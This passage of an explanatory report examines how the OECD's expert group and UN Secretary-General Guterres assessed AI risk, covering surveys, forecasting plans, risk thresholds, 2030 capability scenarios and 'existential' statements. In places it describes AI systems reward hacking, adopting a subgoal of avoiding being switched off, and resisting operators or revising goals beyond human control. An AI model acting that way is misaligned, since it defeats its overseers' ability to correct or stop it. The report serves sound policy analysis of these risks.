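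The summary carries the usual disclaimer, and no government has agreed that these are the ten greatest risks.

### "Some experts argue"

The OECD's 2024 chapter on the future of AI discusses loss of control more openly. The key findings at the start include an argument, attributed to "some experts", that difficulties in aligning AI with human preferences could result in humans losing control of AGI. The next sentence adds that the plausibility and nature of AGI are disputed.

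Further on, the OECD sets out the argument missing from the CV example, starting with reward hacking. A social media company tells its system to increase users' engagement, and the system promotes extreme posts because these keep people scrolling. This meets the company's objective but perhaps not its users' needs. A more capable system would pursue its objective through subgoals, which are intermediate steps it works out for itself, and some of these might conflict with the values behind the objective. One possible subgoal is to avoid being switched off, since the system can't achieve its objective while it is off. The chapter credits this point to a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, the Expert Group's co-chair. If AI systems learned to improve themselves, all this might happen too quickly for people to intervene.

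The main objection in the chapter is that AGI may be extremely hard to build, which would make worry about misalignment premature. The OECD cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun for this objection. It adds that the research includes few peer-reviewed articles, uses poor modelling techniques and lacks standard terms.

The argument requires a system that plans, acts on its own and resists correction, but such a system could be mediocre at most human tasks. The experts at the OECD's own 2022 workshop thought that narrow AI could pose existential risks too. Yet the OECD describes AGI as the level of advancement "hypothesised as needed for such scenarios". If that description is right, anyone who thinks AGI is centuries away can set the risk aside. Doubts about AGI are good grounds for doubting some versions of the scenario, but the chapter gives them too much weight.

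The OECD often uses this attributed wording. The Secretariat writes for 38 governments that have not taken a position on AGI, and the phrase "some experts argue" lets it report an alarming claim without endorsing it. It also uses the phrase for lesser future dangers, such as mass persuasion by advanced AI, but states without attribution that AI can exacerbate bias. The difference in wording broadly follows the evidence, since there are recorded cases of bias but none of an AI system permanently escaping human control.

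"Some" could mean three members of the group or thirty. The OECD had its panel's scores and had calculated the variance for every item, so it could have published how many members gave loss of control 8 or more and how many gave it 2 or less. The chapter reports only that members rated it both among the most and among the least important. This still shows that they had strong and opposite opinions, whereas "views differ" could also have meant mild disagreement.

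The same members largely agreed that the absence of robust methods for aligning AI with human values was one of the most important future risks. The lack of such methods is the main reason people give for fearing a loss of control, but it probably worried more members than loss of control did. Members who worry about unfair hiring or extreme posts on social media want better alignment methods, as do those who worry about extinction, but only the latter have a reason to score loss of control highly. The high rank of misalignment in the OECD's lists is therefore poor evidence that the experts feared a catastrophe.

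The group was still divided in June 2024. Several members wanted a separate programme of work on AGI and asked what governments would do if it arrived by 2027, as some company leaders predicted. Others thought AGI got too much attention from people predicting doom or utopia. One said that big technology companies often drive these discussions to help secure funding. Another suggested giving priority to the risks with the best empirical support and the largest impact.

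Ranking risks by empirical support would largely settle the dispute in advance, because speculative risks have no record of past cases and would land near the bottom however large they are. Ranking by the worst conceivable outcome would let a risk reach the top just because someone could imagine a catastrophe. The importance scale avoided both problems by letting each expert decide how to weigh evidence against severity, but the resulting scores don't show how each expert did so.

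The members found it easier to agree about what to do. According to the chapter, they thought these the most important solutions:

- liability rules for harm caused by AI
- a requirement that AI systems disclose that they are AI
- research on evaluating AI systems and preventing accidents and misuse
- "red lines" that prohibit certain uses
- controlled training and deployment of high-risk systems

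Moratoriums or bans on advanced AI won less agreement, as did international declarations on the risks of AGI. Most of the favoured measures appeal both to people who fear harms such as fraud and to people who fear extinction. Tests of what a system can do, for example, are useful to both groups, but the measures would not serve both equally well. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent accidents it would survive, but no court would be left to award damages after an existential catastrophe. Controlled training addresses the worst cases more directly, since it could stop a dangerous system before anyone used it.

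### Forecasts that never appeared

The survey could not show how likely the members thought any risk was, and the OECD knew this. When members raised the question of speed in September 2023, the Secretariat replied that it would carry out "super forecasting" with more attention to dates. By June 2024 the Strategic Foresight Unit had designed an exercise with Hypermind, a forecasting company, and planned to invite the members in July.

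The idea was to obtain probabilities for the benefits and risks that the Expert Group had identified, and to compare the experts' answers with those of superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events who need not know much about AI. The comparison would have been useful because people who study a danger may have rated it highly before they began. If superforecasters had given much lower probabilities than the experts, a government would have had to ask why. It could not simply have believed the superforecasters, though, because their record comes from questions that are settled within a few months or years, and nobody can have a record of predicting human extinction.

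It is unclear what became of the exercise, and no published set of its probabilities is known. Hypermind's *Learn more about the science of collective intelligence*, a list of research with or about the company, includes a 2024 paper by the OECD's Global Strategy Group called *Futures of Global AI Governance*, so some of the work may have gone into that paper. In November 2024 the OECD reported that the Expert Group's scenarios had been a key input to a Global Strategy Group meeting on the same subject, but it didn't mention any forecasts. The OECD had called the exercise experimental, and an organisation may reasonably withhold experimental results if it doubts the method. As a result, the OECD's published work on AI risk between 2022 and 2024 discusses at length what might happen but includes hardly anything about how probable the group thought it was.

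Researchers elsewhere have since asked experts for probabilities. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi survey of 272 experts, in which participants could revise their answers after seeing how others had answered. In the resulting paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 risk areas, assuming business as usual. If those 18 areas were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The areas surely overlap, so the implied chance is lower.

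The forecast is much less startling given its examples of catastrophic harm, which are more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses. The United States has lost about that much money to a single hurricane, and recovered. So someone could accept the whole forecast and still believe that AI poses no existential risk. Its advantage over the OECD's importance scores is that people can check it against actual deaths and losses in five years, whereas no event could show that a score of 8 should have been a 6.

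### When a risk becomes too great

A list of priorities does not establish when a government should act. By 2024, many policymakers had turned to thresholds for this purpose. A developer that reached a threshold might have to do more testing, report to an authority or stop. The best-known thresholds are based on the computing power used to train a system. At the June 2024 meeting, members noted that outside experts considered these limits arbitrary. One member proposed surveying a wider range of experts on thresholds and related safety policies, with an emphasis on academia and civil society, because governments already consulted companies regularly.

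In the survey, which ran from August to October 2024, 166 experts from the OECD's wider network indicated how far they agreed with 98 statements (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Three of the paper's six authors worked at the OECD. In the parallel public consultation, the OECD asked in *Seeking your views* whether limits based on computing power were appropriate, which other kinds of limit would be valuable and what should happen to systems that exceeded them.

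The Expert Group received preliminary results in November 2024. According to the OECD, participants agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that academics and civil society should take part. They wanted several kinds of threshold, based on different measures and serving different purposes. They thought a good threshold should be verifiable by outsiders, enforceable by an authority, slow to go out of date and properly justified. Thresholds based on computing power meet the first two criteria well, since chips and electricity can be measured, but they meet the third less well, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computation.

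Thresholds had more fundamental difficulties. There were no reliable methods for estimating the risks or assessing what models could do, the people who helped set thresholds might have conflicts of interest, and participants disagreed about what should happen when a system crossed one. For example, nobody can enforce a rule that a system must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of escaping control without a reliable way to estimate that chance.

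In the discussion, some members of the Expert Group doubted that thresholds always make sense. They compared them with speed limits, which work because the danger rises substantially above a certain speed. If a risk grows smoothly, any particular limit will be hard to defend. Other members distinguished the size of a risk, which can be a matter for evidence, at least in principle, from how much risk society should tolerate, which is a matter of values on which AI experts have no special authority. The group's survey a year earlier had combined these questions, since a member who rated a risk 8 for importance was both estimating the danger and judging how much it should matter to governments.

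The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, returned to the subject in a session at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. By the time the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* described that session, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all published safety frameworks with thresholds at which they would consider the risks of their own systems unacceptable. Governments mostly had not set such limits. A company's own limit is better than none, but the company can change it, and the experts in the survey had agreed that companies should not decide such things alone.

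## Plausibility: the OECD's scenarios for AI to 2030

The Expert Group's survey measured how important its members thought each risk was, and the OECD never published the forecasts that were meant to show how likely the risks were. The OECD's scenarios have the more modest aim of identifying which futures governments cannot yet rule out. A future is plausible in this sense if some evidence supports it and the evidence against it is not decisive, whereas a probable future is likely to happen. For example, a couple buying a house by a river may find it plausible that the ground floor will flood within ten years, whether the chance is 3% or 60%. They might buy sandbags in either case, but at 60% they would be wise to buy a different house.

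The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a similar exercise, gives the usual case for scenarios. When even the range of outcomes is unknown, collecting more data will not produce reliable probabilities, but officials can still check how a policy would perform in several futures. Scenarios also suited the Expert Group because its members disagreed about whether AGI was coming, and a skeptic can help describe a world with AGI without conceding that it will ever exist.

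### Good and bad futures, 2023 to 2024

Under the group's first work plan, members were to develop scenarios for the highest-priority issues and work out what desirable and undesirable futures might look like, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). They did this on 9 November 2023 in what the OECD's *AI Futures* page calls an interactive exercise on AI's possible benefits and risks.

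OECD staff had prepared six desirable futures to go with the six undesirable ones they had drawn from the survey. In the desirable futures, governments control the training and use of high-risk models, developers have strong tools for making AI safe and ethical, countries co-operate, many people share the benefits, controls prevent excessive concentrations of power, and the public exercises strong democratic oversight.

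These futures suit an organisation that advises governments, but most of them were goals. "Strong technical tools for safe and ethical AI" could describe the situation in 2026 or 2060, and tools adequate for a chatbot might be useless against a system that could outwit its developers. Nobody could judge whether such a future was plausible without knowing how capable its AI was.

The OECD's Global Strategy Group, an informal forum that helps to set the organisation's direction, drew on the results for its meeting of 15 and 16 October 2024, which Canada and Greece chaired. According to the OECD (2024), non-member countries, business and trade unions joined the first part, on how the world might govern AI, and the members then met alone to discuss what this meant for the OECD.

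The meeting had its own four scenarios, which the OECD (2024) based mainly on whether global AI governance achieves safety and responsibility, and whether it achieves inclusion and access. It achieves both in the ideal scenario and neither in the worst. In the other two, it achieves one at the expense of the other, so AI is either safe but available to few, or widely available but unsafe.

Like those of 2023, these scenarios don't separate futures by how capable AI becomes. Weak safety rules might cause a steady run of accidents if AI stopped improving and a catastrophe if it became far more capable than people, yet both outcomes would fall under the same heading. The Expert Group tried to fill this gap at its November 2024 meeting by deciding to work on capabilities first. According to the OECD, one expert there argued that nobody could predict AI's effects or identify the right policy questions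 without understanding the technology.

### What to vary, and how far ahead to look

In March 2025 the co-chair Michael Schönstein proposed four scenarios for AI capabilities: a plateau, an incremental advance, a substantial advance and a transformative advance. Each would cover how well AI performed particular tasks, how wide a range of tasks it could handle, and whether it was capable of continual learning, or gaining knowledge and skills after release, as a person does in a new job. The group would then gather evidence for and against each scenario and assess how likely each was relative to the others.

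Several experts thought this approach too narrow, because the four scenarios differed only in how capable AI becomes. They pointed out that the future also depends on how reliable AI systems are, how far their goals match human values, how independently they act, who owns them, how widely people use them and how governments regulate them. Others thought that scenarios with so many variables would be impossible to compare. The OECD records a proposed compromise, in which the group would first describe what the most advanced systems could do and consider their use and social context later. This order was sensible, but it postponed most of the factors that determine whether a capable system is dangerous.

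The experts also questioned the target year of 2035. They said that progress could be extremely rapid and that policymakers needed to know what might happen by 2030. They agreed that it would be useful to consider several dates, such as 2027, 2030 and 2035, but the eventual paper covers only 2030. That is near enough to hold a minister's attention, but too early to guide decisions with long-term consequences. For example, a student who starts medical school in 2026 will still be training in 2030 and may practise until the 2060s.

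There was also some doubt about the continual learning category, because a model that a company retrains every few months may end up with much the same knowledge as one that learns continually. Some participants suggested replacing the category with agency, autonomy or the ability to plan far ahead, all of which matter more for loss of control.

### How the 2026 paper measures AI

Hobbs and colleagues published the resulting scenarios on 3 February 2026 as an OECD working paper. According to a notice at the front, the paper should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or of the member countries of the OECD or GPAI. Delegations from nine countries, including India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, commented on the draft, but this does not commit their governments to it. The OECD says the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026.

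The authors reviewed research published up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts, extended past trends and used standard strategic foresight methods, such as looking for early signs of change. They described the results using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities and are still in a trial version. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The table gives the scores for the four main scenarios and for two variants of the fastest one. "Metacognition" is a system's ability to monitor its own reasoning, and "robotic intelligence" is the ability to act independently in natural surroundings.

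| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | AGI | Super-intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
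| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The scores for 2030 are hypothetical. The starting scores are real assessments of the best systems of late 2024, so they were already old when the paper came out. The paper treats them as the level of 2025, a year in which AI systems earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The stalling scenario therefore assumes slightly less capable AI than the world already had.

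A single score can also hide large differences between abilities. Under "knowledge, learning and memory", AI systems score 3 out of 5 because they are excellent at processing and retrieving information but very poor at learning on the job. That combination would be highly unusual in a person, so it is hard to interpret the score as three fifths of human level.

### The four scenarios

Suppose a charity wants to use AI to organise a conference in 2030. If progress stalls, the AI can draft the invitations and compare hotels, but staff have to write detailed instructions and check the results for invented facts. If progress slows, it can carry out a clearly defined task that would take a person hours or days, such as finding and booking a venue, and ask for approval of important decisions. If progress continues, the charity can give it a budget and a date and let it deal with speakers and suppliers,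 work that would take a person a month. If progress accelerates, the AI can pursue the charity's broader aims, and might conclude that a conference is a poor way to achieve them and change the plan.

Hobbs and colleagues compare each scenario with an older technology. Passenger aircraft got much faster from 1930 to 1960, but their speeds then levelled off at about 500 knots because air resistance rises sharply beyond that speed. Discoveries of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, when researchers had already found the easiest ones. The power of computer chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and the cost of reading DNA fell faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 as new methods replaced old ones. The comparisons show that technologies can follow any of the four paths, but not which one AI will follow.

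The main evidence for continued progress is that developers have improved AI by using more computing power and still had room to add more. The computing power used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. An estimate cited in the paper suggests that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Such a training run might need 6 gigawatts of electricity, while all the data centres in the United States together used about 20. Researchers have also found better methods, which halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

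The case for a slowdown is that these gains may not last or spread to other tasks. Much recent progress has come from rewarding models for correct reasoning, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A model trained this way may be no better at calming an angry customer. Developers could also run short of electricity or data, or investors could lose patience.

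Acceleration depends heavily on AI speeding up AI research, but studies of whether AI speeds up programming have produced conflicting results. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks in the same time. In another trial, experienced programmers were about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Newer tools have since replaced the ones tested, so these results are a poor guide to 2030.

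Each main scenario assumes that AI's various abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Each also has two variants that relax this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems become creative and good at monitoring their own work but still cannot reliably remember what they learned last week. In June 2024, a member of the Expert Group had asked for similar scenarios, called "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve sharply while familiar flaws remain. The variants are probably more realistic than the main scenarios, since AI's abilities have developed unevenly so far.

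### The arithmetic of task length

The paper also estimates the length of the tasks AI could complete by mid-2030, measured by the time a human expert would need. The estimate starts from data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The best system in the data had about a 50% chance of completing a 137-minute software task, and the task length at that success rate had been doubling every seven months.

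If that rate continues for 56 months, the length will double eight times, from 137 minutes to about 35,000 minutes, or 24 days. In the slowing scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and the length reaches about two days. In the stalling scenario, the length doubles once, to about four hours, and stops growing. In the accelerating scenario, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the length reaches more than a month.

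This calculation uses 24-hour days. Someone who works 40 hours a week would need over 14 weeks to work 24 such days, so the continuing scenario implies considerably more than the "month" of human work in its description. However, most employers would not leave a system unsupervised if it failed half the time. At an 80% success rate, the best system in the data managed only 26 minutes.

The accelerating curve is the least reliable. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67), so even an infinite number of doublings would take only 70 months. The formula therefore implies that AI will complete infinitely long tasks in under six years. The paper stops the curve at one month, beyond which it considers the measure unreliable, and calls the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". With 30% instead, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027. With 3% it would arrive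 in 2034, and with no acceleration, in 2037.

### AGI and superintelligence

In the AGI variant, AI is at least as capable as humans on all nine indicators. This definition is stricter than the one in the OECD's 2024 chapter because it includes physical work. A system that outperformed everyone at office work but could control only clumsy robots would not meet it, yet might do enormous damage through computers alone. A government that waited for AGI in this sense before preparing for loss of control could easily wait too long.

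In the superintelligence variant, AI exceeds human level on the seven indicators that are mainly about thinking, perceiving and communicating. It might do so by working faster, on a larger scale or more accurately than people, or by doing intellectual tasks that people cannot do at all. The indicators compare AI with people, so they are of little use above human level. The table's ">5" covers everything from a system slightly better than a human accountant to one whose plans no human could follow.

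The paper calls both variants speculative but concludes that the evidence leaves every scenario and variant, including these two, plausible by 2030. The two judgements are compatible because a speculative outcome can still have trends and arguments in its favour. This was a considerable step for an OECD publication, since the organisation's 2024 chapter had dwelt on doubts about whether AGI was possible. The conclusion concerns what AI might be able to do, not whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

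### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

The March 2025 proposal included an assessment of the scenarios' relative likelihood, but the paper contains none. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the future of AI is too uncertain for such an assessment. The experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions and disagreed with one another.

Asked what level of performance they expected in 2030, the experts gave answers that matched the slowing and continuing scenarios. Some also found acceleration or superintelligence plausible by then, and some found a standstill plausible. A busy reader is likely to miss these answers because they appear near the end of the paper. The executive summary reports only that the experts agreed no scenario could be ruled out, so the reader may assume that all four are equally likely.

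The lack of probabilities makes it harder for a government to weigh the costs of preparing for a scenario. Suppose an emergency plan for very advanced AI would cost 1 billion euros, save 50 billion if progress accelerated and save nothing otherwise. The plan is worth its cost if the chance of acceleration is above 2%, but a finance minister who knows only that acceleration is "plausible" can't judge whether the chance is that high.

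Other organisations have given probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* puts the chance of a plateau at 5% and of a continued pace at 50%. The minister can use these figures, but they may inspire too much confidence, and spending heavily on the basis of a guess might be worse than admitting ignorance. We have no set of comparable cases to check whether 5% should have been 1% or 15%, and the OECD paper's own arithmetic shows how far a result can move when one guessed number changes.

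Scenarios work well for choosing measures that are useful in all of them. A government can decide to hire people who can test AI systems without knowing how probable each scenario is, because they will be useful whether progress stalls or accelerates. Scenarios are much less helpful for deciding on expensive measures that are useful in only one scenario, as preparations for an existential risk often are. Publishing the spread of the experts' answers, as one participant had proposed in November 2024, would have helped with these decisions. A government can plan better if it knows, for example, that most experts put the probability of a danger at 1% and a few put it at 40% than if it knows only that nobody has ruled the danger out.

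### What the scenarios leave out

None of the OECD's scenarios includes an attack, a serious accident or an AI system that resists its operators. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, even where it outperforms humans. In the continuing scenario, AI works independently within limits that people set, and in the accelerating scenario it can revise its own strategic goals. The indicators do not measure whether AI would respect those limits or whether people could stop it if it revised its goals badly, which are the central questions about loss of control.

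The British Government Office for Science wrote fuller scenarios. It varied six things, including how fast AI improves, whether it remains controllable, how widely people use it and how far countries co-operate. AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios. In one of these, people use AI sparingly and security measures contain most of the harm, while in the other they use it widely and similar measures work less well. A government that knows how capable AI will be therefore still can't tell how much harm to expect. In the scenario where AI improves fastest, companies and countries neglect safety as they race one another, and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

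The British report also warns that without government intervention AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms", which is much more direct than anything in the OECD's paper. But it is no more official than that paper, since every page carries a note that it is not a statement of government policy. It gives no probabilities either. With six variables, it is also harder to tell what evidence would count against a scenario, as some members of the Expert Group had feared.

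The OECD's work on agentic AI might have filled some gaps in its scenarios. When Francesca Rossi introduced the subject in March 2025, she divided the actions of such systems into three levels: affecting the world, such as by transferring money; consulting resources and using tools; and choosing which resources or processes to use. She warned that the parts of these systems sometimes interact without the user's full control and that the risks of a whole system were difficult to assess. Other participants worried about errors that build up over many steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. According to the OECD, these participants wanted people to check the systems' work at critical points.

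The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), published ten days after the scenarios, has a narrower purpose. It identifies the features that appear most often in definitions of agentic AI, compares them with the OECD's definition of an AI system, and presents data on how quickly people are adopting AI agents. Regulators need an agreed definition before they can write rules, but it will not settle which systems need watching. Members of the Expert Group observed in November 2024 that a language model connected to other software could affect the world whether or not it counted as an agent.

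### The scenarios against the evidence of 2026

AI has advanced faster on software tasks since October 2025 than any of the paper's curves. By February 2026, when the OECD published the paper, the best models could complete software tasks that take people about 12 hours half the time, according to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science. In the stalling scenario, they would manage four-hour tasks in 2030. The continuing curve would have reached 12 hours in early 2027, and the accelerating curve around the end of 2026. In the same figures, the task length was about four minutes in March 2024, which implies a doubling roughly every three months rather than every seven. The Government Office for Science cautions that the figures cover one kind of task, at partial reliability, and do not imply that AI can work as independently on other tasks.

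AI had also improved quickly at mathematics before the paper came out. Hobbs and colleagues reported that its score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, rose from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. This is only limited help in choosing between the faster scenarios, because the experts expected mathematics to improve quickly in any case, given the high-quality data developers have for it.

AI's role in AI research is more informative, since the accelerating scenario partly depends on it. Hobbs and colleagues report that by October 2025, staff at leading AI companies were using AI coding assistants to help develop new models, and AI systems had independently produced better algorithms for data centres, chip design and AI training. This process had therefore begun, although the conflicting trials of coding assistants left the size of its effect unclear.

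The authors doubted that progress would accelerate partly because the AI systems they reviewed often struggled to generalise beyond their training data, which could make it hard for them to contribute the new ideas that advance a field. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve was a partial exception. It generated many possible algorithms, tested them automatically and built on the best, and it found new solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. But the method needs an easy way to check success, which many research questions lack. AI could therefore speed up research considerably while people still had to judge the results that computers can't check, and progress might accelerate for a time until those people could not keep up.

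The stalling scenario, as the OECD described it, is no longer plausible for work on a computer, though AI could still plateau above its 2025 level. The slowing scenario is possible only if progress slows sharply, because two more doublings from 12 hours would already bring AI to the two days that the scenario allows for 2030. The continuing and accelerating scenarios fit the evidence best. However, the accelerating scenario would still require AI to reach human-level social skills, memory and judgement within about four years, and the results in software and mathematics are only indirect evidence about those abilities.

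None of these results concerns physical work, so they don't rule out even a standstill in robotics. The OECD's "Digital-Only AI" variant, in which systems become very good at office work but remain clumsy with objects, may prove more accurate than any of the four main scenarios.

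## Existential threat: what the UN secretary-general has said

The OECD's scenarios describe what AI may be able to do by 2030 and leave out most of what could go wrong. UN secretary-general António Guterres has been more willing to name the worst outcome. On 16 September 2026, near the end of his ten years in office, he listed runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats", according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He is not known to have defined "existential", so readers have to infer his meaning from the dangers he describes and the measures he requests.

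### The statements from 2017 to 2026

| Occasion | Who calls AI existential | Dangers he stressed | What he asked governments to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, September 2017 | Nobody | Effects on jobs, security and society | Nothing specific in the remark he later recalled |
| Press briefing, June 2023 | Experts, as he reported | Generative AI in general | Take the experts' warnings seriously |
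| Security Council, July 2023 | AI's creators, as he reported | Misuse, malfunction, AI combined with nuclear weapons or biotechnology | Agree rules for military AI, ban autonomous weapons by 2026 |
| Davos, January 2024 | Guterres himself | AI developed without guardrails | Work with technology companies on managing risks |
| Security Council, December 2024 | Nobody, in the UN's account | Military AI, nuclear weapons, disinformation | Set international guardrails, ban autonomous weapons |
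| Security Council, September 2025 | Not Guterres, in the UN's account | AI-guided targeting, cyberattacks, deepfakes | Keep human control of force, regulate coherently, protect information, help poorer countries |
| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Nobody | Speed, concentrated power, loss of truth | Agree safety tests and red lines, fund poorer countries, require transparency |
| Press conference, September 2026 | Guterres himself | "Runaway" AI, a race to the bottom | Set up contacts and common guardrails among the leading AI states |

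Guterres first raised AI in the General Assembly in 2017, when he called it a "game changer" that could speed up development but might have a dramatic effect on jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies". Nine years later, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he recalled the remark and added that only two other leaders had used the words "artificial intelligence" in 2017. The 2017 remark could apply to any very disruptive technology, and it does not suggest that AI could escape human control.

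His language changed in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In late May, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a press briefing on 12 June, Guterres reported that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat and said the world must take their warnings seriously. He was not necessarily endorsing the warnings, since people can take precautions against a threat without believing it is real.

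He went a little further on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) reported that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He added that failing to act on these risks would be a dereliction of duty towards present and future generations. He himself called AI a long-term global risk, which is a weaker claim, since a long-term risk need not threaten humanity's survival.

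Most of the speech concerned more immediate dangers. Terrorists, criminals or governments could use AI to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", and AI-assisted cyberattacks were already hitting infrastructure and the UN's peacekeeping operations. Malfunctioning systems were "another huge area of concern". He did not describe a system that pursues its own goals against its operators' wishes, although many of the experts he cited had that danger in mind.

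By January 2024 the secretary-general was making the claim himself. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he spoke of serious, "even existential" threats from runaway climate change and from AI developed without guardrails. This was more than two years before his statement of September 2026. His speeches in between show no steady rise in alarm, and only some of them use the word "existential".

### "Humanity's fate" and the algorithm

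In December 2024 Guterres told the Security Council that a "black box" algorithm should never decide humanity's fate, according to the United Nations' *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council*. He repeated the idea in September 2025. Both times he was talking about war, not superintelligence. He wanted people to make every decision to use force, above all the decision to use nuclear weapons.

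This is probably the clearest route to an existential catastrophe in any of his speeches, and it requires no AGI. Suppose an early-warning system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. If another AI system recommends a counterstrike and nobody has time to question it, a fairly ordinary error could start a nuclear war. Something close to this kind of false warning happened in 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a satellite warning of American missiles and correctly judged it to be false. The danger is less speculative than an AI takeover because there is at least a short record of near misses.

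The UN's summary of the 2025 debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, opens by reporting that speakers thought the misuse or weaponisation of AI could "pose an existential threat to humanity". Readers could easily attribute that phrase to Guterres because the headline refers to him, but the summary does not. Yoshua Bengio, addressing the Council by video, warned of misalignment and a loss of human control, while Guterres spoke about weapons, cyberattacks and faked recordings. According to Mishra, in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, Guterres also wanted governments to close the "AI capacity gap" between rich and poor countries.

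### The warnings of 2026

On 1 July 2026 Guterres introduced the Scientific Panel's first report. The transcript, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (United Nations, 2026), does not contain the word "existential". He told governments "Do not wait" and drew one lesson from the report, which was that governments and people will lose influence over the outcome the longer they let AI develop without common rules.

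Five days later he opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva to which every member state was invited. He said AI systems were writing code, acting online and making choices "with less and less human oversight", and that institutions built for machines that follow commands were not ready for "machines that decide". He warned that some lines, once crossed, "cannot be uncrossed", and that people alive today may be the last generation able to set the terms on which humanity lives with machines.

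That is close to an existential risk in the strict sense, because if no later generation could set those terms, humanity would have permanently lost control of its future. But he did not call this an existential threat, and he may have meant something milder, such as that rules are easier to write before an industry becomes powerful.

His requests in Geneva fit the milder reading better. He asked for common minimum standards and testing methods for the most advanced systems, which would help against a loss of control, but he spent more time on other measures. He proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test systems for children before release, prevent them from generating sexual images of children, and connect children in distress with a human being. He asked AI companies to disclose their use of carbon, water and land, and to run every data centre on renewable energy by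 2030. He also promised proposals for a fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. These other measures may all be good ideas, but adopting them would not rule out losing control of an advanced AI system.

Guterres was milder still in Shanghai on 17 July, when he told a Chinese government conference that AI could be humanity's greatest opportunity of the century and could "also become one of its greatest risks" (Guterres 2026, *Secretary-General*).

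By mid-September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, saying that people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and leaders of some of the largest AI companies had called for slower development. Slodkowski (2026) reports in *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* that Guterres said the world could not afford to ignore such concerns, especially from people on the front lines of the technology. Guterres feared that competition might lead to "a gigantic disaster" at the global level.

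He also directed his request to fewer countries. In 2023 he had told the Security Council that governing AI required a universal approach and that the UN was the ideal place for it. Now he wanted the countries with the greatest capacity in advanced AI to set up contacts, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. In practice, these are chiefly the United States and China. The narrower request is more realistic, because those two governments could restrain most of the leading developers without waiting for the other 191 UN members. But it gives up some of what he had promised developing countries in Geneva, where he had celebrated that every country had a seat at the table.

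In his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, he urged leaders to regulate AI, according to *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026). *What will the next leader of the UN need* (Lederer, 2026) reports that he asked whether they would govern it "before it governs us". Like his remark about the last generation, the question could mean a literal loss of control or a society that lets software make too many of its decisions.

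### Does he mean "existential" strictly?

The list of September 2026 is the best test, because Guterres used one word for three different problems. Inequality fits the strict definition worst. It can shorten lives and bring down governments, but there is no obvious way for it to cause extinction, and societies have become more equal before, as much of Europe did after 1945. It could be existential only if it became permanent, which might happen if a small group used AI to hold power forever. Guterres came close to this idea in Geneva when he warned of power imbalances "hard-wired into technology". In September, though, he was talking about deepening inequalities, which could still be reversed.

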